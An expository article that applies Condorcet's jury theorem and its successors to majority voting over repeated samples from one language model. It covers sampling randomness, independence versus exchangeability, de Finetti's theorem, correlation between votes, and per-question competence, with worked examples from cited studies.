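# Jury theorems with dependent voters and majority votes over samples from one model

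## Condorcet's theorem and votes over repeated samples

A jury theorem relates the probability that a group's vote is correct to the number of voters and how reliable each one is. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, judge independently, and are each right more often than wrong, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and the majority of a very large group is almost always right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such theorems form the technical core of arguments that defend democracy on the ground that many people deciding together find the truth. Economists and computer scientists also use them.

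Since 2022, engineers have been asking one language model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. This is a vote in which every voter is the same program. Does Condorcet's theorem, or any later jury theorem, give a reason to trust the winning answer? To understand the problem, we first need to know why one program gives different answers to the same question.

### Why the same question gets different answers

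A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the software samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and affects all later scores, so a chance difference in the first line of a solution can lead to a different number in the last line.

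The temperature setting, T, controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every score by T before it applies softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.99 at T = 0.2, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 1.4. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows the effect with a request for an unconventional cat name, sent three times at each of several settings. At T = 0.2, all three replies were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". At T = 1.4, the model produced "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews".

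At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, a rule known as greedy decoding. Even so, the same question often gets different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because a computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order here depended on how many other users' requests the server was handling at the time. Once the company fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

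That kind of variation is an unintended effect of how the system runs. People who want to take a vote normally set the temperature above zero so that sampling varies the replies.

### Self-consistency

The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google. At the time, the usual way to get a model through a maths problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples so that the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The answer usually came from greedy decoding, which gave one reply per question. The method keeps the prompting but samples many complete replies. It then discards the reasoning, extracts each final answer (for arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is"), and returns the most common one.

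Voting over repeated samples relies on the intuition that a hard problem has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Correct replies should therefore agree with one another more often than incorrect ones do, but nothing in the procedure ensures that errors will differ in this way.

Majority voting substantially improved accuracy on the benchmarks of the time. With 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. This 17.9-point gain is not a direct test of a jury theorem, which compares one random voter with many. The baseline was a single greedy reply, so both the decoding method and the number of replies changed. The paper also reports a null result on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, where the smallest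 model tested, UL2-20B, scored 0.0% with either one reply or 40. Voting can't help if the model hardly ever produces the right answer.

The researchers tried weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to the reply it came from, instead of counting all answers equally. With an adjustment for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count. The model gave nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong replies, so the weights did little to distinguish them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists more elaborate schemes that other researchers have since built. Some weight samples by the model's stated confidence, and others draw more samples on questions that look hard. The survey still treats the plain count as the basic form.

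Voting is most attractive when nobody can check the answer. Checking requires an answer key, an expert, or a verifier (a second program built to judge the first), but a vote only requires that someone can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters and much harder for essays. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that people now turn to AI especially for questions they cannot assess themselves, and that when in doubt, they ask another model or ask the same one again.

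Majority answers are now also used to train AI systems. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions that come without answers. The model samples many replies to a question, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and each reply earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how reliable these majority labels are in new or specialised fields, where answer keys and trustworthy verifiers may not exist. A wrong majority in training rewards the model for the replies that contain the error, which is more serious than getting one maths problem wrong.

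### What the theorem states

A sample is one complete reply, and a vote is the final answer in that reply. A majority is more than half of the n votes. The per-question accuracy θ is the probability that one sample is right on a given question.

Condorcet's own text does not follow modern mathematical form, so the usual statement comes from later authors. Take a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them right, and an odd number n of voters who each pick one. The theorem makes two assumptions about the voters:

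- **Independence.** The events "voter 1 is right", "voter 2 is right" and so on are independent. Learning that some voters are right tells you nothing about the rest.
- **Competence.** Each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability exceeds 1/2.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right increases with n and converges to 1 as n grows without bound.

Condorcet's restriction to two answers matters for self-consistency, which selects the most common answer. With two answers and an odd number of votes, that answer always has a majority. With more than two answers, it can win with far less than half the votes, and the condition for it to be right is different.

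Taking n to be odd is a convenience. When n is even, the vote can tie. Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that if a fair coin settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. For example, two voters are both right with probability θ² and split with probability 2θ(1−θ). Half of the splits go the right way, so their accuracy is θ² + θ(1−θ) = θ, the same as one voter's.

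The theorem has two conclusions, which people who cite it often conflate: a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and a large enough group is practically certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first increasing reliability and the second infallibility. It accepts the first as a fair account of the wisdom of crowds but rejects the second as untenable for real groups, and it suggests treating a theorem that implies infallibility as an argument against its own premises. The first conclusion does not imply the second, because accuracy could rise with every added pair of voters and still level off at, say, 0.84.

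The law of large numbers rules this out under Condorcet's assumptions. As independent votes accumulate, the share of correct votes converges to θ. Since θ is above 1/2, the probability that more than half the votes are correct, making the majority correct, goes to 1.

The probability that the majority picks the more likely of two answers converges to 1 as votes are added, but the number of votes needed to get close to 1 depends on how far θ lies above 1/2 and can be impractically large. The 2026 analysis of training labels uses a standard bound, which states that for an odd number n of independent votes, the probability that the majority picks the less likely answer is at most exp(−2n(θ − 1/2)²). At θ = 0.7, the bound guarantees that this probability is below 1% with 59 votes. At θ = 0.51, the same guarantee takes about 23,000. Fewer votes are actually needed in both cases, but the requirement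 is still much larger at θ = 0.51.

### What two more votes add

The first conclusion has a short proof, which yields a formula that also covers voters the theorem excludes. This derivation follows Liu, who notes that the same formula appears in an earlier paper, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024).

A majority of 2k+1 votes, where k is any whole number from zero up, requires k+1 votes. Adding two votes raises the total to 2k+3 and the number needed for a majority to k+2. Let X be the number of right votes among the original 2k+1. If X is k−1 or less, the majority stays wrong, because two more right votes bring the number of right votes to at most k+1. If X is k+2 or more, the majority stays right whatever the new votes are. The new votes can therefore change the result only when X is k or k+1.

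In one case, X = k, so the old majority was wrong by one vote. The majority becomes right if both new votes are right, which happens with probability θ². In the other case, X = k+1, so the old majority was right by one vote. The majority becomes wrong if both new votes are wrong, which happens with probability (1−θ)².

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Independence gives the probability of each starting position:

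P(X = k) = C(2k+1, k) · θ^k · (1−θ)^(k+1)

P(X = k+1) = C(2k+1, k+1) · θ^(k+1) · (1−θ)^k

The two counting factors are equal, because choosing the k right votes out of 2k+1 is the same as choosing the k+1 wrong ones. Multiply each starting position by the probability of a flip and subtract the losses from the gains:

gain = C(2k+1, k+1) · θ^(k+2) · (1−θ)^(k+1)

loss = C(2k+1, k+1) · θ^(k+1) · (1−θ)^(k+2)

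The two expressions share everything except one factor, which is θ in the gain and 1−θ in the loss. Since θ − (1−θ) = 2θ−1, the change in accuracy is

**C(2k+1, k+1) · (θ(1−θ))^(k+1) · (2θ−1)**

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction of the change depends only on the last one, that is, on whether θ is above or below 1/2. The size of the group affects only how large a change two more votes make.

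When θ = 0.7, a single vote is right with probability 0.700. Going from one vote to three (k = 0) adds 1 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, which raises accuracy to 0.784. Going from three to five (k = 1) adds 3 × 0.0441 × 0.4 = 0.053, which raises it to 0.837. When θ = 0.4, going from one vote to three changes accuracy by 1 × 0.24 × (−0.2) = −0.048, from 0.400 to 0.352, and accuracy keeps dropping as more votes are added.

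| Votes | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.51 | θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.519 | 0.317 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.522 | 0.290 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.267 |

Each added pair of votes changes the accuracy by less than the pair before it, whether accuracy is rising or falling. At θ = 0.7, the second pair adds 63% as much as the first, and later pairs add even less, so most of the benefit of voting comes early. The middle column shows a voter barely better than chance. Its gains are tiny but shrink slowly, and the accuracy after 101 votes is only about 0.58.

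The right-hand column shows the theorem in reverse. A group's accuracy at 1−θ is 1 minus its accuracy at θ, so if each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority's error rate approaches 100% as the group grows, just as its accuracy does when each voter is right 60% of the time. A jury of 40% voters is therefore most accurate when it has only one member.

Measurements on a language model show the same pattern. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge other systems' coding work. The model gave a binary verdict on each item of a checklist (a rubric), and the researchers collected every verdict nine times. On about a fifth of the items, a single verdict was more often wrong than right. For those items, the majority vote matched the reference label 10.5% of the time with one verdict, 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4%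 with seven and 0.0% with nine. The researchers had grouped items by their share of right verdicts across the nine runs, so the last figure is zero by definition, because an item with fewer than half of its nine verdicts right always loses a nine-verdict majority. The decline through three, five and seven verdicts is more informative.

### The argument to be tested

Put the theorem next to the practice and an argument suggests itself.

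1. The samples that a model gives on a question are independent of one another.
2. Each sample is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. So, with enough samples, the majority is almost certainly right.

Sasahara and colleagues state Condorcet's result that the reliability of independent, better-than-chance advisers approaches certainty as their number grows. They name self-consistency among the systems that rely on the same logic. They then ask what happens when the assumptions fail.

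For questions with two answers, the theorem derives (3) from (1) and (2), provided that all voters are equally accurate. Equal accuracy seems unrealistic for a human jury, but it is easily met here because every vote comes from the same model with the same prompt and settings. The doubts about the argument therefore concern only whether (1) and (2) are true.

People who rely on Condorcet's theorem sometimes concede that its independence premise is false. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that classifies the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The tool takes a majority vote of three classifiers, which run on the same underlying model but receive different inputs. The paper cites Condorcet as the motivation but acknowledges that the classifiers are not independent. Their individual accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and the majority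 vote's was 87.7%. The paper counts this as consistent with the theorem under weak positive correlation. But three independent classifiers with those accuracies would reach 94.3%, nearly eight points above the best single classifier, while the actual vote was only one point above it.

That example mixes different inputs and many different recordings, so it does not show whether the theorem applies to repeated samples on a single question. It does reveal an ambiguity in the argument. "Independent" and "more likely" are both claims about probability, which depends on what one holds fixed and what one leaves to chance. One can fix the question and let only the sampler vary, or one can also draw the question at random, from a benchmark or from the questions users ask. Each premise may look plausible under one of these readings, but the theorem applies to repeated sampling only if both premises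 hold under the same reading.

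## Whether samples from one model are independent

The argument's first premise is that the samples a model gives on a question are independent. The obvious reason to accept it is that the samples have no contact with one another. When a user sends one prompt 40 times as separate requests, the model begins each reply from the prompt alone and never processes the other 39. (Asking again within one conversation is different, because the earlier reply then becomes part of the new prompt.)

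Votes sampled separately from one model are causally independent, meaning that no vote affects another. Condorcet's theorem needs probabilistic independence, which means that learning one vote is right must not change the probability that the others are right. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) distinguishes the two properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer probabilistic independence from causal independence. For example, a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but jurors who all heard the same convincing liar will still tend to be wrong together.

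### How common causes correlate votes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained such patterns in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Under his common cause principle, if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, and the correlation disappears once one knows whether that cause occurred. He said the cause "screens off" one event from the other.

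His example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17² = 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with bad food, both actors are ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as independence requires. The same holds on the other nights, where the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

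Common causes usually make correct votes positively correlated. One correct vote is evidence that the circumstances favour the truth (for example, that the witnesses are honest), which makes the other votes more likely to be correct too.

To make votes independent, we have to hold all their common causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if we consider only innocent defendants, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more likely that the sun was shining, and so more likely that the next juror also acquits. We therefore have to fix the weather as well as the truth about the defendant.

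Samples from one model have many causes in common. They share the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the score of every token. They also share the training data, which affects the samples through the weights, as well as the question, the wording of the prompt and sampling settings such as the temperature. Samples can still be independent despite these common causes.

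But a common cause produces correlation only if it varies. If the restaurant food were bad every night, each actor would be ill on 80% of nights, and knowing that one was ill would not change the probability that the other was. So whether samples are independent depends on what we hold fixed.

### With the question held fixed

Fix the model, the exact prompt and the settings. The only thing left to vary is the stream of random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Write Uᵢ for the stream behind sample i, and f for the fixed process that turns a stream into a reply:

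reply i = f(Uᵢ)

If the streams are independent, the replies are too, because applying a fixed function to independent inputs gives independent outputs. Whether a reply is right depends only on the reply, so the votes are also independent, and each is right with the same probability θ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) therefore treats the correlation between separate samples on one question as zero by construction. It reports a measured run-to-run correlation of about 0.0007.

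The tokens within a reply depend on one another, but each reply counts as only one vote, so this dependence affects θ and not the relation between votes.

Independent votes can still be nearly unanimous. Suppose an error in the training data leads the model to give the same wrong date in 95% of its replies to a history question. Most of 40 samples will share the mistake. Each reply has a 95% chance of containing the wrong date whatever the other replies contain, so the votes are independent, although many people would call them correlated. The problem is the model's low competence on this question, since θ is at most 0.05. In the extreme case, greedy decoding with software that fixes the order of its arithmetic makes all replies identical. θ is then either 0 or 1, and the votes still meet the definition of independence.

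Premise 1 is therefore true if we read it as a claim about one fixed question. The theorem then requires premise 2 to hold for that same question, so θ must be above 1/2 there, whatever the model's average across questions.

### With the question drawn at random

If a model has θ = 0.9 on half of a benchmark's questions (the easy ones) and θ = 0.5 on the other half (the hard ones), its average accuracy s is 0.7. If we draw a question at random and sample the model twice, both votes are right with probability 0.9² = 0.81 on an easy question and 0.5² = 0.25 on a hard one, which averages to 0.53. Two independent votes with accuracy 0.7 would both be right with probability 0.49.

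The extra 0.04 arises because the first vote is evidence about whether the question is easy. If the first vote is right, the probability that the question is easy rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and the next vote is right with probability 0.53/0.70 = 0.76. If the first vote is wrong, the next is right with probability 0.57. The question affects both votes, as the food does in the restaurant example.

The same numbers apply to a user with a single question who thinks it is equally likely to be easy or hard for the model. The samples are independent given θ, but the user does not know θ, so each vote changes the probability the user should assign to the next vote being right.

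Votes on a random question are exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeable means that reordering the votes does not change their joint probability. In the example, right-right-wrong, right-wrong-right and wrong-right-right each have probability 0.103.

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable sequence of right-or-wrong results has the structure of this example. Let Xᵢ be 1 if vote i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives the statement in this form: if X₁, X₂, … is an infinite exchangeable sequence, there is a probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence of results x₁, …, xₙ with k ones,

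**P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)**

The votes behave as if someone first drew a value of θ from μ and then drew every vote independently, each with probability θ of being right. On a benchmark, μ is the distribution of θ over the questions, and the integral is an average over them. Liu uses the theorem this way for repeated calls to one model, and contrasts this case, where only the questions differ, with juries whose members differ in competence.

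If we have only a record of right and wrong votes, and we judge that their order carries no information, de Finetti's result lets us reason as if there were a hidden θ. The spread of θ then accounts for all of the dependence among the votes. The result is less useful for a benchmark, because we built that mixture ourselves and could have written down its formula without any theorem.

Kirsch's proof also shows where μ comes from. The share of right votes among the first N, raised to the power k, is an average of products of k results. Products that use some vote more than once make up at most (k−1)ᵏ/N of the total, so their contribution vanishes as N grows. By exchangeability, all the other products have the same expected value, the probability that k different votes are all right. The expected k-th power of the share therefore approaches that probability for every k, and these probabilities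 determine a single limiting distribution, which is μ. Anyone with an answer key can estimate μ by drawing many samples on each question, recording the share that is right, and making a histogram of those shares.

### The correlation between two votes

The correlation ρ follows from μ. Kerns and Székely (2006) derive the covariance in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, and ρ is that covariance rescaled to a maximum of 1. E denotes the average over randomly drawn questions and over the sampling.

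1. A single vote is right with probability E[θ] = s. Since Xᵢ is either 0 or 1, its variance is s(1−s).
2. Given the question, two votes are independent, so both are right with probability θ². Over random questions, E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[θ²].
3. The covariance of two votes is E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ] = E[θ²] − s², which is the variance of θ.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single vote gives the formula that Bay and Yearick use:

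**ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1−s))**

In the example, θ is always 0.2 away from its mean of 0.7, so Var(θ) = 0.04 and ρ = 0.04/0.21 = 0.19. For votes with equal accuracy, ρ is also the probability that the next vote is right after a right one, minus the probability that it is right after a wrong one. Here, that is 0.76 − 0.57 = 0.19.

A variance is never negative, so ρ is at least 0. ρ is at most 1 because θ² is never larger than θ. The table compares three benchmarks, each with an average accuracy of 0.7.

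| θ across the questions | Var(θ) | Next vote right after a right one | Next vote right after a wrong one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 0.21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On every single question in the table, the samples are independent. The three values of ρ differ only because the questions differ.

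Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from public logs in which Meta's Llama-3 models answered each question 10,000 times. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, ρ was 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the competition problems in MATH, the values were 0.48 and 0.61. The software drew the samples independently, so all the correlation comes from differences between questions. For the smaller model on GSM8K, an average accuracy of 0.77 and a ρ of 0.47 imply that θ has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so accuracy on a typical question is far from the average.

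ρ therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. If the model were equally likely to answer every question in a benchmark correctly, ρ would be 0. Adding some very easy and some impossible questions would raise ρ, even with the same model and settings.

### Why the sequence must have no end

De Finetti's exact form can fail for a finite sequence. Kerns and Székely use the example of drawing both balls, without replacement, from an urn that holds one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. The two results are exchangeable, because 0-then-1 and 1-then-0 each have probability 1/2, but they always differ. If they came from a mixture, the probability of two ones would be the average of θ². That probability is 0, so θ would have to be 0 with probability 1. The probability of two zeros is also 0, so θ would also have to be 1 with probability 1. No distribution μ can satisfy both requirements.

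The difficulty is that the draws are negatively correlated, while a mixture can only produce a ρ of zero or more. Negative correlation also limits how long an exchangeable sequence can be. If each of n votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of right votes has variance

nσ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)

If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total of n votes cannot be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(n−1). With ρ = −0.01, there can be at most 101 votes. An infinite sequence must satisfy this bound for every n, so its ρ cannot be negative.

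A mixture is still a good approximation to a short stretch of a long finite sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). For right-or-wrong results, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives their bound as 4k/n, where k is the number of votes considered and n is the length to which the sequence could be extended. The bound applies to twice the largest difference between the true probability of any event and the probability the mixture gives it. For five votes out of a possible 1,000, the bound is 0.02, so some mixture gives every event a probability within 0.01 of the true one. For five out of a possible 10, the bound is 2, which any mixture would satisfy because probabilities never differ by more than 1.

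A user can always ask a model for one more reply, so fresh samples meet de Finetti's condition, at least in the idealised sense that Liu adopts. Votes drawn without repeats from a stored set of replies do not meet it, because the set runs out. If a researcher saves 100 replies to a question, 70 of them right, the sequence ends after 100 draws, and each right reply drawn leaves fewer right replies for later draws. The correlation between any two draws is −1/99.

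### When samples on one question are not independent

The argument that replies to a fixed question are independent assumed that each reply uses its own independent stream of random numbers. Software can break this assumption without any visible error, and the way to check for this is to examine a log of repeated runs.

The simplest fault is a cache. To save money, a program may store the reply to a prompt and return it whenever the same prompt comes in again. Forty votes are then one vote counted forty times. The evidence is in the full text of the replies. Independent samples often agree on a short answer such as "B", but at an ordinary temperature they will almost never match word for word through a page of reasoning. Response times that drop to almost nothing after the first request point the same way. (Some services cache only the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt, which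 does no harm, because the software still draws new tokens for each reply.)

Reused random seeds can have the same effect. Software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If two samples share a seed and θ is 0.8, both are right with probability 0.8, whereas independence would give 0.64. Sometimes a program uses a different seed for each sample in a run but reuses the same list of seeds in every run. The votes within a run may then look normal while the second run repeats the first, which a researcher could easily mistake for a stable result. Comparing each sample with the same-numbered sample in the next run can reveal the repetition. Small rounding differences can make two replies diverge partway through, so even a long shared opening is suspicious.

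Some systems save computation by generating the opening of a solution once and continuing it several times. Bay and Yearick note that attempts with a long common opening are more alike than attempts that branch early. The formula for ρ also applies to openings in place of questions. Suppose θ = 0.6 on some question, but half of the possible openings lead to a right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The variance in accuracy between openings is 0.3² = 0.09, and the correlation between two votes from the same opening is 0.09/(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375, even though the question is fixed.

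In a log, the replies can be grouped by their first lines, and some groups are correct far more often than others. If each run uses only one opening, the evidence of dependence is in the differences between runs. With 40 independent votes per run and θ = 0.6, the share of correct votes should have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across runs. With one opening per run, the variance formula above gives about 31 points.

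Other decoding methods make answers less likely to repeat than they would be in independent draws. A program may reject a reply whose answer has already appeared, or return a list of the most probable replies with no repeats. If a question has two possible answers and two votes have to differ, the vote always ends in a tie, as with the two draws from the urn. Milder versions of these methods still reduce repeats, and the share of right votes varies less from run to run than it would with independent draws.

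One can compare the variation between runs with what independence predicts without an answer key, by counting how often a particular answer, such as "42", appears in each run. More variation than predicted suggests that the votes within a run share something, and less suggests that the software is forcing the votes to differ or repeating the same seeds in every run.

The comparison does have to be made one question at a time. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, if ρ_b is the correlation due to differences between questions and ρ_w is the correlation left once the question is fixed, the correlation over a whole benchmark is

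ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w

For the smaller Llama model on MATH, ρ_b is 0.48. If a fault added a within-question correlation of 0.1, the variance between 40-vote runs on a single question would be nearly five times as large as it should be. Over the whole benchmark, however, ρ would rise only from 0.48 to 0.53, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.55 that Bay and Yearick report for the healthy log.

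## Competence on average and competence on each question

Samples on a fixed question are independent, so Condorcet's theorem applies to them if θ is above 1/2 on that question. A good benchmark score does not establish that θ is above 1/2 on that question, because the score averages over many questions.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recession is imminent. Each economist has a 0.99 probability of being right on the easy questions, which make up half the total, and a 0.49 probability on the difficult ones. Each is therefore right 74% of the time overall. But the majority of a very large panel is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time, less often than a single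 economist.

The economists' votes are independent on each question, and their average accuracy is well above 1/2. This is evidently not enough for a jury theorem. We also need to know how accuracy varies from question to question.

### Three competence conditions

Dietrich and Spiekermann set out three competence conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Write Rᵢ for the event that voter i is right, and x for the facts that we hold fixed. These could be just the correct answer, or everything that influences more than one vote. Each condition requires P(Rᵢ), or P(Rᵢ | x) where the facts are fixed, to be the same for all voters, and adds one of these requirements:

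- **Unconditional competence:** P(Rᵢ) is above 1/2.
- **Conditional competence:** P(Rᵢ | x) is above 1/2 for every possible value of x.
- **Tendency to competence:** as x varies at random, P(Rᵢ | x) is at least as likely to equal 1/2 + ε as 1/2 − ε, for every ε above 0.

For samples from one model, x is the question, and the model, the rest of the prompt and the settings are fixed. P(Rᵢ) is the average accuracy s, and P(Rᵢ | x) is θ. Unconditional competence requires only s > 1/2, while conditional competence requires θ > 1/2 on every question. Tendency to competence allows misleading questions, but requires at least as many questions at θ = 0.6 as at 0.4, at least as many at 0.9 as at 0.1, and so on for every pair of values equally far above and below 1/2.

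That definition works when θ has only a few possible values. If θ varies continuously, the condition is a comparison of the heights of its density curve at the two points. If one question on a real benchmark has θ = 0.437, there will rarely be another at exactly 0.563, so a researcher would have to compare ranges, such as 0.35–0.45 with 0.55–0.65.

Each condition supports a theorem about an odd number of voters:

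| Theorem | Votes must be independent | Competence condition | Accuracy as votes are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's | without fixing x | Unconditional | Rises towards 1 |
| Conditional | given each value of x | Conditional | Rises towards 1 |
| Competence-Sensitive | given each value of x | Tendency | Rises towards a limit below 1, unless conditional competence holds |

"Rises" includes staying level in a few special cases, such as when θ is 0 or 1 on every question. The theorems become more general down the table. The Conditional theorem reduces to Condorcet's if x has only one possible value, and the Competence-Sensitive theorem reduces to the Conditional one if θ is above 1/2 on every question.

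The economists satisfy unconditional competence but not the independence condition paired with it in the table, because one economist's right answer is evidence that the question is easy. Their answers are independent given each question, but they violate both of the remaining competence conditions, so nothing in the table covers them.

### The tension between independence and competence

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the theorem's competence and independence premises can't be justified together for a panel of judges, because competence is justified for a case drawn at random and independence for a fixed case. Highly misleading evidence is the exception, so a judge is right more often than wrong over the whole run of criminal cases. The votes are independent only once we fix the case, including its evidence and the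 judges' deliberations, since nothing then remains that could make one judge's vote informative about another's.

Putting more facts into x makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible. Suppose x contains only whether the defendant is guilty. Judges may well be right more often than not both for guilty defendants and for innocent ones, but judges who hear the same lying witness will tend to be wrong together. Adding the testimony to x removes that source of correlation. But x can now take values in which the witness lies convincingly, and in those cases each judge is probably wrong.

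The two premises don't logically contradict each other, since both would hold if a court never faced a misleading case. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the tension between them to realistic decision problems, which almost inevitably include some misleading ones.

The tension applies to samples from one model, in some ways better than it does to human voters. With people, it is hard to say when x contains enough of the common causes. Dietrich's list of possible ones includes the room temperature and birds singing outside the court. With a model, we can list all the common causes, and fixing them makes properly drawn samples exactly independent, so the only remaining doubt is whether θ is above 1/2.

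It is difficult to check whether voters are competent on a single question. Dietrich argues that an observer can often see which answer the evidence favours, and infer that most voters will choose it, without learning whether they are competent. Suppose 95 of 100 samples answer "yes". Then θ is probably near 0.95 if "yes" is correct and near 0.05 if it is not. Finding out which requires knowing the correct answer, which would make the vote unnecessary.

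Dietrich also gives an argument against widespread incompetence. Someone who notices that they are wrong more often than right on some natural class of yes-or-no questions can become competent by reversing every judgment. A developer could do the same with a model that scored 40% on a set of two-answer questions. This does not work for misleading questions scattered among easy ones, because it would also reverse the correct answers to the easy ones. The developer would need to recognise the misleading questions in advance.

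### The limit accuracy for two answers

Assuming only a tendency to competence avoids the dilemma because it allows some questions to be misleading. We can then no longer conclude that a large enough vote is practically certain to be right, but we can calculate from the distribution of θ the limit that the probability of a correct majority approaches as votes are added.

1. On a question with θ above 1/2, Condorcet's theorem applies, so the probability that the majority is right goes to 1.
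2. On a question with θ below 1/2, the theorem works in reverse, so the probability goes to 0.
3. On a question with θ exactly 1/2, right and wrong majorities are equally likely for every odd number of votes, so the probability stays at 1/2.

Averaging over the questions gives

**limit accuracy = P(θ > 1/2) + ½ · P(θ = 1/2)**

This formula holds for every distribution of θ, including those that don't satisfy tendency to competence. The condition affects whether accuracy rises on the way to the limit.

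Average accuracy can rise with more votes even though voting lowers accuracy on every misleading question that the model sometimes gets right. Liu bases his analysis on the symmetry between θ and 1−θ. Accuracy on a question with θ = 0.4 and one with θ = 0.6 averages exactly 1/2 for any number of votes, because voting gains on one what it loses on the other. Under tendency to competence, we can pair off every misleading question in this way. The remaining questions all have θ of at least 1/2, and more votes never lower accuracy on those.

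Take a model with θ = 0.9 on 40% of the questions, 0.6 on 30%, 0.4 on 20% and 0.1 on 10%. This satisfies tendency to competence, since 0.9 is more common than 0.1 and 0.6 is more common than 0.4. The average accuracy is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63

Each question at 0.1 can be paired with one at 0.9, and each question at 0.4 with one at 0.6. These pairs make up 60% of the benchmark and contribute 0.30 to accuracy however many votes are taken. The remaining questions, 30% of the benchmark at 0.9 and 10% at 0.6, contribute 0.33 with one vote and 0.40 in the limit of many votes, so overall accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.70.

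Another model has θ = 1 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.725, nearly ten points higher than the first model's, but it violates tendency to competence because it has questions at 0.45 and none at 0.55. The majority is always right on the first half and, with enough votes, almost always wrong on the second. Voting therefore lowers the model's accuracy from 0.725 to 0.50, which is 20 points below the first model's majority-vote accuracy.

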